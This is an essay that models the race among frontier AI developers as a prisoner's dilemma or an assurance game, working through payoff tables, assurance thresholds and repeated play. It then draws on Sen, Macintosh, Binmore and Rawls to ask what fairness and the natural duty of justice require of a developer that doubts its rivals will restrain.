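# Prisoner's Dilemma or Assurance Game: Modelling the AI Race and What Fairness Asks of Each Developer

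## What separates a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game?

The AI race is the competition among a handful of companies and state projects, called frontier developers, to build the most capable AI systems. Many of their leaders say that the pace is dangerous and that they would slow down if their rivals did too. On one Saturday in September 2026, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development, even if it meant less growth, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Three days later, Martin argued in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, that the labs' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

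The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game are models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They differ in whether a developer that promised to slow down has reason to break its word when its rivals do slow down. If it would still do better by pulling ahead, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. If each would rather slow down along with the others, and races only for fear that they won't, they are in an assurance game.

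### Restraint and racing

Suppose two frontier developers, A and B, must each choose between restraint and racing. Restraint means accepting a slower or safer pace, though proposals differ on how much slower. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading labs, wants developers to pace the growth of their models' abilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up, and he expects that progress would "still seem fast" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a stricter version in which a lab stops all its frontier training runs, the huge computations that produce each new leading model, and perhaps its smaller experiments on capability as well. Its researchers move to product work and to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Restraint can also come later, when a developer holds a model back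 because something looks wrong, as Amodei discusses in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A developer that races does none of this. It starts the next training run as soon as it has the chips, and its best people work on making the model more capable.

Irving's pause is conditional, because the lab resumes training if the others don't follow. The simplest games leave out such conditions. A and B each choose once, at the same time, so neither sees the other's choice first.

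That makes four possible outcomes, and four payoffs for each developer. A gets R if both restrain, T if it races alone, P if both race and S if it restrains alone. The letters stand for the usual labels "reward", "temptation", "punishment" and "sucker", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also uses. For simplicity, B's payoffs mirror A's.

A payoff here covers everything a developer cares about, including profit, prestige, national security and the chance that someone builds a system nobody can control. A prisoner's dilemma therefore doesn't require selfish players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who rationally pursue any goals, even generous ones, may all end up with less of what they want than if they had acted otherwise. Two developers who each believe the world is safer with them in front can face as severe a dilemma as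 two who only want money.

A dominant choice is one that is better for a player whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for either player.

### One number changes the game

Let R be 4, P be 2 and S be 0, and let T be 5. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

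| T = 5 | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the top left cell, both developers restrain and get 4 each. Either could get 5 by racing while the other restrains, so the cell is not an equilibrium. In the top right, A restrains alone and gets 0, but would get 2 by racing. The bottom left is the same with the roles reversed. In the bottom right, both race and get 2 each, and neither has a reason to switch to restraint because it would then get 0. Racing is therefore dominant and mutual racing is the only equilibrium, although both developers would prefer mutual restraint.

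This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which T > R > P > S. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would serve less time if both kept quiet than if both confessed.

Now lower T from 5 to 3 and leave everything else alone.

| T = 3 | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

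In the top left cell, a developer that switched to racing would now drop from 4 to 3, so both keep restraining. In the two mixed cells, the developer restraining alone would rather race (2 instead of 0), and the one racing alone would rather restrain (4 instead of 3). The bottom right cell is still stable. There are now two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and no dominant choice.

An assurance game has R above T and P above S. In the cases that matter here, R is also above P, so mutual restraint is the better of the two equilibria. The economist Amartya Sen gave the assurance game its name in 1967. It is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts.

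*Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2009) uses a story about two men in a rowboat to show how small changes in a situation can turn one game into another. At first the men sit one behind the other, each with his own pair of oars, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake. Each will row whether or not the other does, so cooperation is easy. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man rowing alone sends the boat in circles, and the game becomes a stag hunt. If they return to the first arrangement but no dinner is waiting, they can be in a prisoner's dilemma. The men are equally trustworthy in all three cases.

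The two games also differ in what a player needs to know. In the prisoner's dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each player needs to know only its own payoffs. Its best choice is the same whatever the rival intends. In the assurance game, A should restrain if it is certain that B will restrain, and race if it is certain that B will race. Skyrms (2001) writes in *The Stag Hunt* that the conflict in the prisoner's dilemma is between individual rationality and mutual benefit, while in the stag hunt it is between mutual benefit and personal risk.

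### The assurance threshold

Real developers are certain of neither, so the useful question is how confident A has to be. Call A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain q. The expected payoff of each choice is then an average of its two possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

- restraint: qR + (1 − q)S
- racing: qT + (1 − q)P

Restraint is at least as good as racing when the first is at least as large as the second. Collecting terms gives

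q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S)

and solving for q gives the lowest value at which this holds, the assurance threshold:

q* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

P − S is what a developer loses by restraining when its rival races, and R − T is what it loses by racing when its rival restrains. The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of both, so it rises as the loss from restraining alone grows.

In the second game, P − S is 2 and R − T is 1, so q* is 2/3. Suppose A thinks B is 60% likely to hold back. The expected payoff is 0.6 × 4, or 2.4, for holding back and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2, or 2.6, for racing. A should therefore race, even though it thinks B will probably hold back and mutual restraint is the outcome it likes best. If A thinks B is 70% likely to hold back, the expected payoff is 2.8 for holding back and 2.7 for racing, so A should hold back.

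If B is also at 60%, B races as well. An observer would then see two developers racing at full speed while both say they would rather not, just as in a prisoner's dilemma. To tell which game they are in, the observer would need to know how each developer would act if it were sure the other would hold back, and that is hard to observe while neither is sure.

The boundary between the two games is also more gradual than the definitions suggest. With the other payoffs fixed, q* is 1/2 when T is 2, 2/3 when T is 3, 0.8 when T is 3.5 and about 0.95 when T is 3.9. It reaches 1 when T equals R. Once T exceeds R, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and no probability is high enough. If racing alone is almost as good as mutual restraint, a developer in an assurance game therefore needs to be nearly certain that the other will hold back before doing the same. In practice such a game may look much like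 a prisoner's dilemma, so two analysts who agree on nearly everything else can disagree about which game it is.

All this depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, a study of how states cooperate with no government above them, held that only the order matters in a game played once. That is right for the prisoner's dilemma, where a dominant choice stays dominant whatever the size of the gaps between payoffs, but it seems too strong for the assurance game. If S rises from 0 to 1, the payoffs stay in the same order, but q* falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and the developer that was 60% confident should now restrain.

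### Two ways for an equilibrium to be better

In 1988, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten worked out two standards for deciding which equilibrium rational players should expect when a game has two. In the example, the standards lead to different equilibria.

One standard is payoff dominance. An equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it is better for everyone, so mutual restraint, at 4 each, payoff-dominates mutual racing, at 2 each. The other standard is risk dominance, which depends on how much a player loses by departing alone from each equilibrium. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) explains that, for two players, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of these losses. Either developer would lose 2 by departing alone from mutual racing, but only 1 by departing alone from mutual restraint. The products are 2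 × 2 = 4 and 1 × 1 = 1, so mutual racing is risk-dominant.

A quicker test works for symmetric games. If A has no idea what B will do and treats the two possibilities as equally likely, A should race when T + P is greater than R + S. Here A should race, because 3 + 2 is greater than 4 + 0. This test is equivalent to checking whether q* is above one half.

Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, though they knew, according to van Damme and Carlsson, that the justification was open to question. Harsanyi later dropped that ranking. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi 1995) instead selects the equilibrium with the highest theoretical probability, estimated from the strength of each player's incentives.

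The argument for payoff dominance is that A and B would surely agree on restraint if they could talk, and since both know this, they shouldn't need to talk. Van Damme and Carlsson find this unconvincing because it comes close to assuming that the two will reason as a group. Their counterexample is a bet in which you win $10,000 if a second person accepts the same bet and lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is the better equilibrium, yet Van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking it over. Declining pays nothing either way, so the threshold q* is 90,000 / (10,000 + 90,000), or 90%. Talking may not make either person that confident that the other will accept.

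In laboratory experiments, neither standard reliably predicts what people do. Van Damme and Carlsson cite experiments in which subjects often failed to reach the better equilibrium. Skyrms cites some of the same experiments, by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, as evidence that people will sometimes hunt stag even at a risk.

Assurance is harder with more players. Suppose four developers face the payoffs of the second game, and restraint is the better choice only if all the others restrain themselves. A single racer leaves the rest with S. Each developer still needs to be two-thirds sure of restraint, but now from all three rivals. If their choices are independent, it has to be about 87% sure of each one, since 0.87 cubed is about two thirds. Van Damme and Carlsson prove more generally that, in games where the risky choice succeeds only if everyone makes it, the safe choice becomes risk-dominant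 as the number of players grows, even when its payoff is very low.

### Chicken, Deadlock and Harmony

Other orderings of the same four payoffs give other games, and three of them come up in arguments about AI.

Changing one payoff in a game already described can produce Chicken, Deadlock or Harmony. In Chicken, T is the highest payoff and P the lowest, so each developer wants to race if the other restrains and to restrain if the other races. In Deadlock, the developers prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. In Harmony, restraint is the dominant strategy.

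| Game | R | T | P | S | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Race | Race |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Restrain | Race |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Race | Restrain |
| Deadlock | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Race | Race |
| Harmony | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Restrain | Restrain |

Deadlock is the easiest to overlook, because with these numbers the developers act just as they would in a prisoner's dilemma. But a treaty that bound both to restraint would leave each worse off in Deadlock, whereas it would leave each better off in the dilemma. Oye passes on a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that anyone who sees conflict should check whether the parties have any common interest before asking why they failed to act on it. Oye's own example is an arms race in which the United States and the Soviet Union both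 prefer racing to arms control. The AI counterpart would be two developers who each think they would lose more than they would gain from any delay, whatever they say about wanting a slowdown.

### What repetition changes

In the games described so far, each developer chooses once. Real developers choose again with every new AI model and can respond to what their rivals did last time. This can make restraint an equilibrium even when each round, taken alone, is a prisoner's dilemma.

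In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma one hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash commented on a draft of the results and distinguished games with a fixed last round from games in which another round is always possible. If the last round is fixed, neither player has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. If another round is always possible, there is an equilibrium in which each player cooperates until the other defects and then never cooperates again.

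In Skyrms's example, the payoffs in one round are R = 3, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 1, and after each round there is a 0.6 chance of another, so the game lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Each player has two strategies: Trigger, the unforgiving one that Nash described, and Always Defect. Two Trigger players get 3 a round, or 7.5 in all, and two defectors get 2 a round, or 5 in all. When a Trigger player meets a defector, the defector gets 4 in the first round and 2 a round after that, for a total of 7, while the Trigger player gets 1 and then 2 a round, for a total of 4.

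Those totals are the payoffs of an assurance game, since 7.5 is greater than 7 and 5 is greater than 4. The threshold for the repeated game is 1 / (0.5 + 1), which is again 2/3. So a player who expected the other to be a defector would still defect from the start. Skyrms concludes that repetition turns the problem of the prisoner's dilemma into the problem of the stag hunt without solving it.

If another round follows with probability w, two Trigger players are in equilibrium when the total from lasting cooperation, R / (1 − w), is at least the total from defecting at once, T + wP / (1 − w). This simplifies to w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). The threshold is 1/2 for Skyrms's numbers and 1/3 for the first game above, where T is 5. In Skyrms's example, mutual cooperation also becomes risk-dominant once w exceeds 2/3.

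It is doubtful that AI developers can count on this, for at least two reasons. First, a developer that expects one decisive lead to end the contest should put w low, because there may be no later round in which anyone could punish it. Second, retaliation works only if developers can tell who has raced. Oye argues that reciprocity among states requires being able to tell cooperation from defection, and a secret training run is not easy to see from outside.

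What anyone can fairly ask of frontier developers depends partly on which of these games they are in. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer that holds back gives something up even when its rival also holds back, because it gets 4 when it could have had 5. In the assurance game, it gives up nothing if its rival holds back too, and loses 2 if the rival doesn't. A duty of restraint would therefore mean forgoing an advantage in the prisoner's dilemma and running a risk in the assurance game. Whether a developer owes either when it has little reason to trust the others is a further question.

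## What did Sen use the assurance game to show?

In Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), each deer hunter knows he must keep to his post, but if a hare runs past, he chases it and gives little thought to the companions who lose their deer. A hunter can catch a hare whatever the others do, so T and P are equal in the usual modern version. If a share of the deer is worth 4 and a hare is worth 2, the assurance threshold is one half. Since a share of the deer is worth more, a hunter leaves only if he is short-sighted or doubts the others.

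Sen came to the game through the economics of public investment. A government deciding whether to build a dam has to weigh costs today against benefits that will go largely to people not yet born. It does this with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which it marks down future benefits. Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, argued that the market rate of interest may be the wrong rate to use, because people's separate decisions about saving may not show how much they are willing to give up for the future. Each person may prefer that everyone save more, but still gain by not saving, whatever the others do.

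### One changed preference

An invented example shows how this can happen. Ten people each decide whether to save one unit of income for the next generation. Each values the benefit to that generation from any one person's saving at 0.6 units. Saving therefore costs the saver 1 unit and brings 0.6, so nobody saves. Yet if all ten save, each gives up 1 and gets ten times 0.6, a net gain of 5. Someone who keeps the money while the other nine save gains 5.4.

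Sen called this the isolation paradox. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) explains that it is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and that the assurance problem differs only in that each person prefers to save when everyone else does. Suppose each of the ten people would dislike being the only one who held back, and that this lowers their payoff for doing so from 5.4 to 4.8.

| What the other nine do | Save | Keep the money (isolation) | Keep the money (assurance) |
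|---|---|---|---|
| All nine save | 5 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Eight save | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| None save | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Only the top row has changed. If even one of the other nine keeps the money, keeping it is again the better choice for everyone else. In Hammond's mathematical version, the population is so large that one person makes no difference to the proportion who cooperate, and the value of cooperating has to jump exactly when that proportion reaches 100%.

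This makes Sen's version of the assurance problem demanding. In the example, a person gains 0.2 by saving if all nine others save, and loses 0.4 if any of them doesn't. Saving is the better choice only for someone who is at least two-thirds sure that all nine will save. If the nine decide independently, that means being about 96% sure that each one will. A game in which seven or eight savers were enough would require less confidence.

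Sen's conclusion about discount rates has met more resistance than the distinction between the games. Warr and Wright (1981), in *The Isolation Paradox and the Discount Rate for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, built a three-period model of an economy in which people care about later generations in the way earlier writers had assumed. In that model, the market rate is the right one for valuing government projects whether or not there is an isolation paradox. This result does not affect the distinction between the two games.

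### Enforcement and confidence

In the isolation paradox, a person who is certain that the other nine will save still gains 0.4 by keeping the money. All ten therefore have reason to vote for a law that makes everyone save, but each has reason to break it if nobody enforces it. In the assurance problem, a person who is certain that the others will save does so willingly, so a law is useful only if it helps create that certainty. John Rawls later adopted this distinction in his theory of justice.

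Two years before Sen's article on saving, Runciman and Sen (1965) argued for enforcement in the prisoner's dilemma in *Games, Justice and the General Will*. They argued that letting the two suspects talk first would change nothing, because each would have reason to break a promise to keep quiet whether or not he expected the other to keep his. Both suspects should therefore be ready to give a third party the power to stop them confessing.

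Runciman and Sen used this to explain Rousseau's remark that a citizen may be forced to be free. Each prisoner's "general will" is to keep quiet, while his particular will is to confess. An enforced contract gives both prisoners the outcome they would rather have. Runciman and Sen also thought that breaking such a contract could fairly be called unjust in Rawls's sense, because both prisoners would have agreed to the contract from a position of equality.

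The article doesn't discuss the assurance game, where much of this argument would fail. In that game, each prisoner would want to keep his promise if he believed the other's. Talk may not be enough to make them believe each other, but neither would have to be forced to keep his promise.

Real penalties can leave people somewhere between the two cases. Suppose two developers are in a prisoner's dilemma with R = 4, T = 5, P = 2 and S = 0, and each is fined 1.5 for racing. T falls to 3.5 and P to 0.5, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game with a threshold of one half. Only a fine above 2 would make restraint dominant. With the weaker fine, the developers still need confidence in each other, but without any fine, no amount of confidence would be enough.

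### Acting as if

In 1965, Runciman and Sen insisted that each person has a single, consistent set of aims. They contrasted this with the economist Kenneth Arrow's account of idealist philosophy, in which a person has one set of values for everyday life and another, truer set for ideal conditions. Sen later worked with several orderings himself. In *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974), he asked how a moral person would rank the four outcomes of a prisoner's dilemma. Macintosh sets out the three orderings that Sen compared in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1991). Here they are for a developer choosing between restraint and racing.

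| Ordering | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone (T) | Both restrain (R) | Both race (P) | Restrain alone (S) |
| Assurance | Both restrain (R) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Restrain alone (S) |
| Other-regarding | Both restrain (R) | Restrain alone (S) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) |

The assurance ordering differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in swapping the top two outcomes. A developer with other-regarding preferences would rather hold back alone than take advantage of a rival that holds back. For such a developer, restraint is dominant, as in the Harmony game.

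Sen's main claim was that people who lack these moral preferences can do better, even by their own preferences, if they all act as if they had them. Suppose A and B both have prisoner's dilemma preferences, with the payoffs 4, 5, 2 and 0 used above. If both act on those preferences, both race and each gets 2. If both act as if they had assurance preferences, and each expects this of the other, both restrain and each gets 4. They would also get 4 each by acting as if they had other-regarding preferences. Sen concluded that people should bring one another up to have moral preferences, or at least to act as if they did.

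Acting as if it had assurance preferences protects A better than acting as if it were other-regarding, provided that A judges B correctly. If A acts as if it were other-regarding, it restrains itself whatever B does, and gets 0 if B races. If A acts as if it had assurance preferences, it races when it expects B to race, and gets 2 if B does.

Macintosh objects that this gives no individual a reason to join in. If B is going to restrain, A gets 4 by keeping up the pretence and 5 by dropping it, so A faces the original dilemma again when choosing what sort of person to be.

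One way out is for each to be able to see the other's character. If B restrains itself only with people it can see are disposed to do the same, A gets 4 by being such a person and 2 otherwise. The philosopher David Gauthier defended a disposition of this kind. Macintosh replies that once B has made its choice, A would do best to drop the disposition, and that if A can't drop it, something is making A cooperate and A isn't choosing rationally. Macintosh instead proposes that people change what they want, so that they cooperate only with those who will cooperate because of that change. He admits that it is a puzzle whether we can control our wants in that way.

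How much this weakens Sen's argument depends on whether he was addressing individuals or groups. Macintosh concedes that it is unclear whether Sen thought a lone individual ought to revise his preferences. The as-if argument seems sound as advice to a group about which habits to encourage, since everyone in the group gets a payoff of 4 instead of 2. But it leaves open who would do the encouraging and whether they could reach everyone whose choice matters.

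Macintosh's doubts about the assurance ordering itself are harder to answer. By his account, Sen thought that two people with assurance preferences could count on each other to cooperate just by knowing each other's preferences and that both were rational. Macintosh objects that if neither can see what the other does, each has reason to cooperate only if the other will, and knowing this about each other doesn't give either of them a reason to cooperate. He seems right, since mutual racing is also an equilibrium of the assurance game.

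Hammond tries changing people's beliefs instead of their preferences. He borrows the idea of quasi-magical thinking from the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, in which people act as if their choice influenced an outcome although they don't really believe it does. Suppose one of the ten savers acts as if eight of the others would save if he did, but only two if he kept the money. Saving then looks worth 4.4 and keeping the money 1.2. Hammond calls this "rational folly", and it can sustain cooperation only if enough people are prone to it. Among a few rivals who watch each other closely, one developer's example might really influence the rest, in which case acting on that expectation would not be quasi-magical thinking.

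Sen also proposed that morality could rank the orderings themselves. A person might put the other-regarding ordering first, the assurance ordering second and the prisoner's dilemma ordering last. We can then describe a developer that races whatever its rivals do but wishes it were the kind that would hold back if its rivals did. With only one ordering, we could say only that it prefers to race. Macintosh objects that someone who ranks outcomes one way and actions another is "conflicted, not moral". This is a fair objection to a theory of rational choice, but many people who face a moral decision may be conflicted in this way.

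### What the payoffs measure

Three years later, Sen (1977) took the idea of several rankings further in *Rational Fools*. He complained that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, sum up what he thinks should be done and describe what he actually does. Sen wrote that someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

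*Rational Fools* also distinguishes two ways of caring about others, sympathy and commitment. If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you feel ill, your concern is sympathy. If the news leaves you feeling no worse but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to act, your concern is commitment. Sympathy fits easily into a single ordering because a sympathetic person who helps also feels better. Commitment is harder to fit in because it can lead people to choose something they know will leave them worse off.

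This matters for any claim about which game people are playing. Suppose an analyst sets T at 5 and R at 4 because a lab would gain more profit and power by racing alone than by slowing down with its rivals. These payoffs measure the lab's interests. Its leaders could accept them, and agree that by the dominance argument racing serves the lab best, but still hold back because they think it would be wrong to exploit a rival's restraint. To predict that they will race, the analyst must also assume that they will follow the lab's interests.

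Now suppose the payoffs record everything the leaders care about, including any dislike of taking advantage of others. If they would hold back once they were sure their rival would too, then T can't be above R, however profitable racing alone would be. Fair-minded people like this are never in a prisoner's dilemma with each other. But the game now explains little, because its payoffs already include the fair-mindedness it was supposed to explain. We say that the leaders hold back because they are in an assurance game, and that they are in an assurance game because they would hold back if others did.

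The game theorist Ken Binmore accepts the second reading and attributes the long dispute over the prisoner's dilemma to "the simplest of misunderstandings". Lehtinen (2011) quotes him at length in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*. For Binmore, payoffs are revealed preferences, so they only describe choices. We give Eve a higher payoff for exploiting Adam's cooperation because we have learned that she would exploit it if she were sure he would cooperate. Adding that she might cooperate after all would then be inconsistent. Binmore thinks anyone who wants to include Sen's sympathy and commitment should do so when writing down the payoffs, before analysing the game.

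Lehtinen accepts that if people cooperate in what looked like a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs must have left out something that mattered to them. But he denies that choices in a game can define its payoffs. We see only the choices people make in equilibrium, and players never get to choose freely among all four outcomes. Asking what Eve would do if she already knew Adam's choice means asking about a situation she isn't in.

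Lehtinen's objection applies to the assurance game because two developers who are both racing have had no chance to show what they would do if each were sure the other wouldn't race. Their choices therefore can't define the payoff that distinguishes this game from the prisoner's dilemma. Binmore's rule keeps an analyst consistent once the payoffs are specified, but someone still has to find out what they are.

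The explanation is also less circular than it first appears, because an assurance game doesn't always depend on fair-mindedness. Rousseau's hunter needs no scruples to prefer his share of the deer to a hare. A developer can prefer mutual restraint out of pure self-interest if it thinks racing alone would probably cause a disaster that would harm it too. The ten savers' game, by contrast, changed from isolation to assurance because they disliked being the only one to hold back, so calling it an assurance game only restates that dislike.

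Sen's answer, in effect, is to keep more than one set of payoffs for each player. A developer might have R = 4 and T = 5 when only its interests count, but R = 4 and T = 3 when everything it cares about counts. The drop of 2 in T measures how much it minds exploiting a rival that has held back. If its rival restrains, this developer gives up 1 in profit and power by restraining too, but that is still what it most wants to do. When its chief executive says "we would slow down if they did", the promise could rest on either set of payoffs. Rivals can check a promise based on interests against what they know of the market and the dangers, but to assess one based on scruples they have to judge the character of the people running the lab.

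## What is Rawls's assurance problem, and how does it condition duty?

John Rawls brought Sen's distinction into political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if none of them knew what their place in it would be, an imagined choice he calls the original position. He calls a society well-ordered when its institutions satisfy the chosen principles and its members all accept those principles and know that the others do. Much of the book concerns whether such a society would last. A fair arrangement can collapse if people stop doing their part, and Rawls thought that just people might stop for a different reason from selfish ones.

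### Why the state answers both problems

Rawls takes up Sen's distinction in section 42, on public goods. A public good is one that everybody gets in the same amount, such as national defence. A citizen is equally safe from invasion whether or not she has paid her taxes, and in a large population her payment makes no noticeable difference to the army. Each person is therefore tempted to free-ride, and nobody can count on voluntary agreements to pay for defence.

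This is an isolation problem, which Rawls calls the general case of the prisoner's dilemma. To solve it, people must recognise such situations and find the binding agreement that would be best for everyone. The assurance problem arises once they have an agreement. Each person is willing to contribute if the others do, but needs to know that they are contributing.

Rawls uses the terms a little differently from Sen, for whom a group's preferences determine which of the two problems it faces. In Rawls's usage, the same group can face both in turn, because it has to find an agreement and then maintain confidence in it.

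A state can help with both. Its tax law settles what everyone must pay, and its penalties take away most of the gain from evasion. The penalties can also give each taxpayer a reason to believe that the others are paying, even if the state never fines anyone. Rawls writes that "the mere existence of an effective sovereign", or even a general belief that the sovereign is effective, has a crucial role. He thinks it superficial to trace political rule only to selfishness and injustice, because just people would need it too.

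Rawls explains why in section 38, on the rule of law. Citizens may know that they share a sense of justice and that each wants to keep to the rules, yet still lack full confidence in one another. Some suspect that others aren't doing their part, so they are tempted to stop doing theirs. Once everyone is aware of these temptations, the scheme may break down. Rawls's example is a voluntary income tax, which he thinks would be unstable even under fairly ideal conditions.

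Suspicion grows more easily when nobody has the authority to say what the rules require, because people can then find excuses for breaking them. Two taxpayers might honestly disagree about what counts as income, and each might conclude that the other is cheating. A government that interprets the rules and punishes violations removes both the excuses and the grounds for suspicion. In a well-ordered society the penalties would be mild and might never need to be imposed, but they would still serve, in Rawls's words, as "men's security to one another". He calls this Hobbes's thesis, after the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Enforcement costs money and can wrongly interfere with people's freedom, so Rawls accepts it only if people would lose more liberty through instability.

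How much assurance people need depends on their motives. In a footnote, Rawls describes two prisoners who each serve one year if neither confesses and five years if both do. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Rawls remarks that the prisoners' problem would disappear if both were utilitarians, or both accepted the principles of justice, and each knew this about the other. If both keep quiet, they serve two years in total, and every other outcome adds up to ten. A utilitarian who cares only about the total should therefore keep quiet if there is any chance that the other will, so the assurance threshold is zero. Rawls's citizens need more assurance because they are willing to do their share only if others do theirs.

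### Temptation and fear

Rawls describes the two causes of breakdown most fully in section 51 and returns to them in section 76. One is self-interest, since a taxpayer benefits from public goods whether or not he pays, and only a small fraction of what his tax dollar achieves comes back to him. The other is apprehension about whether others will do their part. Someone who would willingly pay if the rest did may not pay because he believes, or has reason to suspect, that they aren't paying.

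Temptation is the gap between the payoffs T and R, and fear comes from the gap between P and S. The prisoner's dilemma has both, but the assurance game has only fear, because T is below R.

Temptation also adds to fear. If A knows that B would gain by exploiting A, A has good reason to be afraid, even if B thinks well of A. Rawls therefore expects public institutions to remove both temptation and fear by making cheating unattractive through penalties. Citizens in a well-ordered society then have no reason to suspect one another of cheating.

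Rawls adds that fear is likely to be strongest when it is dangerous to keep to the rules while others break them. He gives disarmament agreements as his example and says that, where people fear each other, "even just men may be condemned to a condition of permanent hostility". S is then far below P. In the assurance game where R is 4, T is 3, P is 2 and S is 0, lowering S to −8 raises the threshold from two thirds to about 91%. Each player now needs to be almost certain that the other will cooperate, even though neither has become greedier.

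### What a sense of justice can do

In section 76, Rawls argues that a shared sense of justice, meaning an effective desire to keep to just rules because they are just, can have the same effect as belief in an effective sovereign. If everyone has this desire, nobody is tempted to gain unfairly at others' expense. If everyone also knows that the others have it, they no longer fear that others will break the rules, so nobody needs to break them in self-defence. Some people will still break the rules now and then, but Rawls expects guilt to help restore the arrangement.

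He also expects such a society to become more stable over time, up to a point. He argues that people tend to reciprocate and come to care about those who clearly mean them well. When citizens see others doing their share, they trust them more, which strengthens their own sense of justice.

It matters a great deal that people know about each other's sense of justice. Suppose A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma with R = 4, T = 5, P = 2 and S = 0, and each would feel guilty about exploiting the other but not about defecting against a defector. If guilt reduces the payoff from exploitation by L, T falls to 5 − L. Once L is above 1, they are in an assurance game, where each has reason to cooperate only if the probability that the other will cooperate is at least 2 / (L + 1). This threshold is 80% when L is 1.5, and still 20% when L is 9.

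A fine of the same size works better because it lowers P as well as T. A large enough fine removes the need for confidence, which guilt of this kind can't do, however strong it is. This may help explain why Rawls keeps the sovereign even in a society of just people. He writes in section 42 that in a large community we shouldn't expect people to trust one another's integrity so completely that enforcement becomes unnecessary.

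Macintosh's objection to Sen applies here as well. Two people who would each cooperate if the other did can still both defect, even if they know each other's motives perfectly. Weithman (2010), in *Why Political Liberalism?*, a study of how Rawls's thought changed, gives a partial answer. Members of a well-ordered society already act justly, so they only need assurance that the others will continue. If each knows that nobody else has sufficient reason to take advantage, nobody has sufficient reason to defect first. This is persuasive for people who start out cooperating, but it doesn't explain how people who start out defecting could stop.

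### The natural duty of justice

Rawls holds that everyone has a natural duty of justice, whether or not they have promised or agreed to anything. It requires us to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us, and to help establish just arrangements where there are none. The duty to help establish them holds at least "when this can be done without too much cost to ourselves" in section 19, or "with little cost" in section 51. These wordings differ slightly, since a cost can be more than little without being too much. The duty to comply has no such proviso, so a citizen can't refuse to pay a just tax merely because it is expensive.

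Natural duties bind people regardless of their voluntary acts, unlike obligations under the principle of fairness, which arise from acts such as accepting benefits. Rawls thinks that basing political ties on those obligations would make the assurance problem harder, because citizens would have to wonder whether others had accepted the benefits in the right way and were bound at all. If a natural duty binds everyone, citizens don't have this doubt.

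It is less clear whether the duty still binds someone who doubts that others will comply. Rawls writes that a sense of justice leads us to do our share when we believe that enough others will do theirs. This describes what just people are willing to do, and doesn't establish that their duty lapses when they lose that belief. He also says that natural duties hold unconditionally, but in context he means that they don't depend on consent or any other voluntary act, which doesn't settle whether they depend on expecting others to comply.

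The difference between complying with institutions and helping to establish them suggests an answer. Suppose a just tax system is working well, and a citizen suspects that a few neighbours are cheating. The system exists and applies to him, so he should pay, however much he resents it. Now suppose almost everyone has stopped paying. There is hardly a system left to comply with, so his remaining duty is to help rebuild it if the burden isn't too great. His doubts about others now matter because they raise the burden he can expect to bear.

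In the assurance game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a developer that is 60% sure its rival will show restraint loses 0.2 on average by restraining itself instead of racing. At 30% it loses 1.1 on average, and if it is sure the rival will race it loses 2. All three levels of confidence are below the threshold of two thirds, so racing has the higher expected payoff in each case. Yet the duty could require restraint even below the threshold if a loss of 0.2 counts as small, as it might, and if restraint would help bring about a just scheme. But 0.2 is an average, and the developer still has a 40% chance of losing the full 2, which a cautious developer could reasonably consider too much.

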